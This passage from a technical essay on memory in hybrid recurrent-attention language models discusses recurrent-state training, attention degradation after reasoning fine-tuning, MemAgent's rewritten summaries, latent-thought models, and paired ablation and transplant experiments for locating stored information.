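Lee and colleagues improved a model's accuracy by training it to make more use of its recurrent state. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to 34.6 per cent, but its accuracy with the recurrent state alone stayed at about 5 per cent. Adding a second training pass, in which attention could not reach the context, raised accuracy with the recurrent state alone to 22.8 per cent and overall accuracy to 38.5 per cent. The state could evidently hold more useful information than ordinary training had taught the model to put there, so a low score in a recurrent-only test does not measure how much a state can hold.

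### Reasoning practice that weakens recall

Training a model to write out its reasoning can damage its attention to distant text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned hybrid models on mathematical problems with written solutions. The models improved at mathematics, but one of them, HypeNet-9B, fell from 67.2 to 9.4 per cent on a needle test with a context of about 256,000 tokens.

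The researchers trace the loss to the matrices that produce queries and keys. These matrices determine where a head looks, while the value matrix determines what it reads there. During training, every pair of positions pushes the query and key matrices by an amount that depends on how strongly the match score between the two affects the error. If each reasoning step depends only on the step before, the average effect for tokens τ positions apart is at most

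C · e^(−τ/W)

where C and W are constants. Nearly all of the training signal then comes from nearby tokens. But a head uses the same matrices at every distance, so changes that help it find a recent step can spoil its match with a distant fact.

The formula limits the signal from distant pairs but doesn't prove that recall must get worse. The researchers observed a similar decay during pretraining, but their models could still recall distant facts afterward, so the decay can't be the whole explanation.

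Their repair gives better evidence of where the damage lies. Without further training, they put the old query and key matrices back into the attention layers and kept every other weight from the fine-tuned model. This raised HypeNet-5B from 65.4 to 76.4 per cent on a harder needle test at the same length, while its mathematical reasoning remained strong. The repair would not have helped if the damage had been confined to the recurrent layers or the value matrices. The two results come from different models and tests, so they don't show how much of HypeNet-9B's 58-point loss the repair would undo. The study also concerns hybrids converted from transformers, and hybrids trained from scratch may be more robust.

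### A summary that the agent keeps rewriting

Written text normally grows, which is one way it differs from a recurrent state. MemAgent, which Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEMAGENT*, introduced, removes this difference. It is a language model that reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it writes a new summary of up to 1,024 tokens that replaces the old one. If q is the question, cₖ the k-th chunk and mₖ the summary after it, then

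mₖ = f(mₖ₋₁, cₖ, q)

This is the update rule of a recurrent network, with text as its state. Each update is a full run of the language model, and the model answers using only the question and the last summary. At about 17 bits per token, the summary holds at most about 17,400 bits, or 2 kilobytes.

Yu and colleagues trained MemAgent with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. On questions that require several facts, the version with 14 billion parameters scored 80.5 per cent with documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1 per cent with 3.5 million. A transformer of the same size, built for contexts of up to a million tokens, fell from 60.2 per cent to zero at 896,000 tokens. MemAgent benefits from reading the question before the document, as recurrent networks do.

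A document of 3.5 million tokens requires 700 rewrites. Written text doesn't degrade between rewrites, but the model has to copy a fact from the first chunk in almost every one of them to keep it. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping the fact through 700 rewrites, the model needs a chance of about 99.985 per cent of keeping it at each one.

*Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (Li, Yeh and Li, 2026) measures where such agents lose information by checking whether the right answer ever appeared in the summary and, if so, whether it was still there at the end. The answer appeared about equally often at all lengths, but at 896,000 tokens it survived in fewer than 30 per cent of the cases where it had appeared. Li and colleagues then divided the summary into four blocks and let the model rewrite only the one it had left unchanged longest. This raised survival to 74 per cent and accuracy from 21.6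 to 49.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues report 75.8 per cent for their own agent at this length. Li and colleagues say they based their tests on the standard Qwen2.5 model. If they ran it without MemAgent's special training, that could explain the gap, and it would mean training can also teach a model to preserve its summary.

### Thoughts that never become words

Latent-thought models, which feed back a vector instead of a sampled word, blur the division in another way. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, write the update as

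zₜ₊₁ = Transform(zₜ, Sₜ)

where zₜ is the current thought and Sₜ is whatever else the model has stored, such as a KV cache.

Each thought gets a full pass through the layers, as a written word does, but it need not correspond to any word. If the update involves no randomness, rerunning the model on the same input would reproduce the thoughts, but not in one parallel pass, because each thought depends on the one before.

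The next table applies the earlier tests to both designs, assuming the latent-thought model is a transformer with the original input still in its context.

| Test | Rewritten summary | Latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stored fact | Read the text | Train a probe on the vectors |
| Transplant the whole memory | Exchange the summaries of two runs between chunks | Exchange the current thought and all cache entries from earlier thoughts |
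| Edit one fact | Change the words and let the agent continue | Shift the vector, which may also disturb other facts |
| Block attention to the source | No effect once the agent has moved on to another chunk | Useful, because the model can still look up the source |
| Replace the content but keep the number of steps | Use a summary from another document | Use thoughts from another problem |

In MemAgent, only the summary passes from one chunk to the next, so transplanting the summary is as complete a test as transplanting the state of a purely recurrent agent. The test is also easier to interpret, because another language model could read the same summary without learning how the first one stores facts. Within a chunk, the model reads its old summary through attention, so tests of the cache apply there.

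The latent-thought model is harder to test because replacing its current thought leaves the original input and the cached entries from earlier thoughts in place. If its answer doesn't change, the model may have used either of them.

### Three copies of one direction

The same difficulty arises for a hybrid agent that writes notes. Suppose such an agent walks the plain corridor, sees the sign "left" and writes "turn left". When it reaches the junction, the direction may be in the note, the recurrent state and the cache entries for the cells. Researchers can remove each in turn.

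The researchers should start with the note, because the recurrent layers have processed it too. Deleting only its cache entries would leave any information from it in the recurrent state, so they replace the note with neutral words of the same length and recompute everything that follows. Any information about the sign that remains in the state and cache then came directly from the sign.

The reset takes place just before the junction and replaces the recurrent state with one from the same cell in a run where the sign was blank and the agent wrote no note. A reset in cell five would be too early, because attention could look up the sign again in cell six and the recurrent layers above it could write the direction back into their states.

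Finally, when the agent reaches the junction, they block its attention to the sign and to cells two to nine, whose entries may also contain the direction. The note stays visible unless they have removed it. The block changes only attention's match scores, so the recurrent state keeps what it took from the sign in cell one. The agent may therefore still have the direction and turn correctly after losing all access to the cached sign. Lee and colleagues rely on this when they block attention to measure what the recurrent state carries.

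The next table compares two imaginary agents over many runs with both signs. In the first, the note, the state and the cache each contain a usable copy of the direction. In the second, only the note and the cache do.

| Intervention | Agent with three copies | Agent with no copy in its state |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the note | correct | correct |
| Reset the state | correct | correct |
| Block the cells | correct | correct |
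| Remove the note and reset the state | correct | correct |
| Reset the state and block the cells | correct | correct |
| Remove the note and block the cells | correct | chance |
| All three | chance | chance |

No single intervention harms either agent's performance, so someone who tried only single interventions might conclude that neither agent uses its note, recurrent state or cache. Only the pair of interventions on the note and the cache distinguishes the two agents, because it leaves the recurrent state as the only possible source of the information.

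Real stores are less reliable, but removing one copy still has little effect. If each of the three copies works in 90 per cent of runs, independently of the others, and the agent guesses when all of them fail, it turns correctly in 99.95 per cent of runs. This falls to 99.5 per cent without one copy, 95 per cent without two and 50 per cent without all three. Detecting the effect of a single removal would take thousands of runs.

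Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of overlap occurs in practice. After the extra training pass, Qwen3.5-4B answered 23.7 per cent of questions with attention alone, 22.8 per cent with the recurrent state alone and 38.5 per cent with both. If it could still answer with both mechanisms every question that it answered with one, then it could answer at least 8 per cent of the questions with either mechanism alone (23.7 + 22.8 − 38.5 = 8.0).

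In Kale and colleagues' experiment, changing the states after Nemotron-H's last attention layer had a larger effect when they also left out that attention layer's contribution at the final token. The share of stories in which the changed states put "kitchen" ahead of the original answer rose by 22 percentage points.

A pair of interventions can also create the behaviour it seems to reveal, because disabling one part of a network may cause a later part to do work it wouldn't normally do. When *HydraHead* (2026) measures the importance of attention heads, it holds the outputs of later attention layers at their normal values so that these layers can't compensate for the altered head. In the corridor, if the agent turns correctly with only the recurrent state available, the state was sufficient, but the agent may not have relied on it when the note and the sign were also available.

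Transplants can help here because they leave content in every store. The researchers could take the recurrent state from a "right" run and keep the "left" note and the "left" cells. If the agent turns right, the state outweighs the other two stores. If it turns left, they can transplant two stores at a time and see which pairs change the turn.

In the switch corridor, transplanting both stores together can hide an effect instead. Suppose the agent looks up the sign in its cache and uses its recurrent state only to track whether it has passed an odd or even number of switches. Neither store contains the current direction, and removing either one reduces the agent to chance. If a donor run has the opposite sign and one more switch, transplanting either its cache entry for the sign or its recurrent state alone reverses the turn. Transplanting both leaves the turn unchanged because the two reversals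 cancel, even though the agent's decision depends on both stores.
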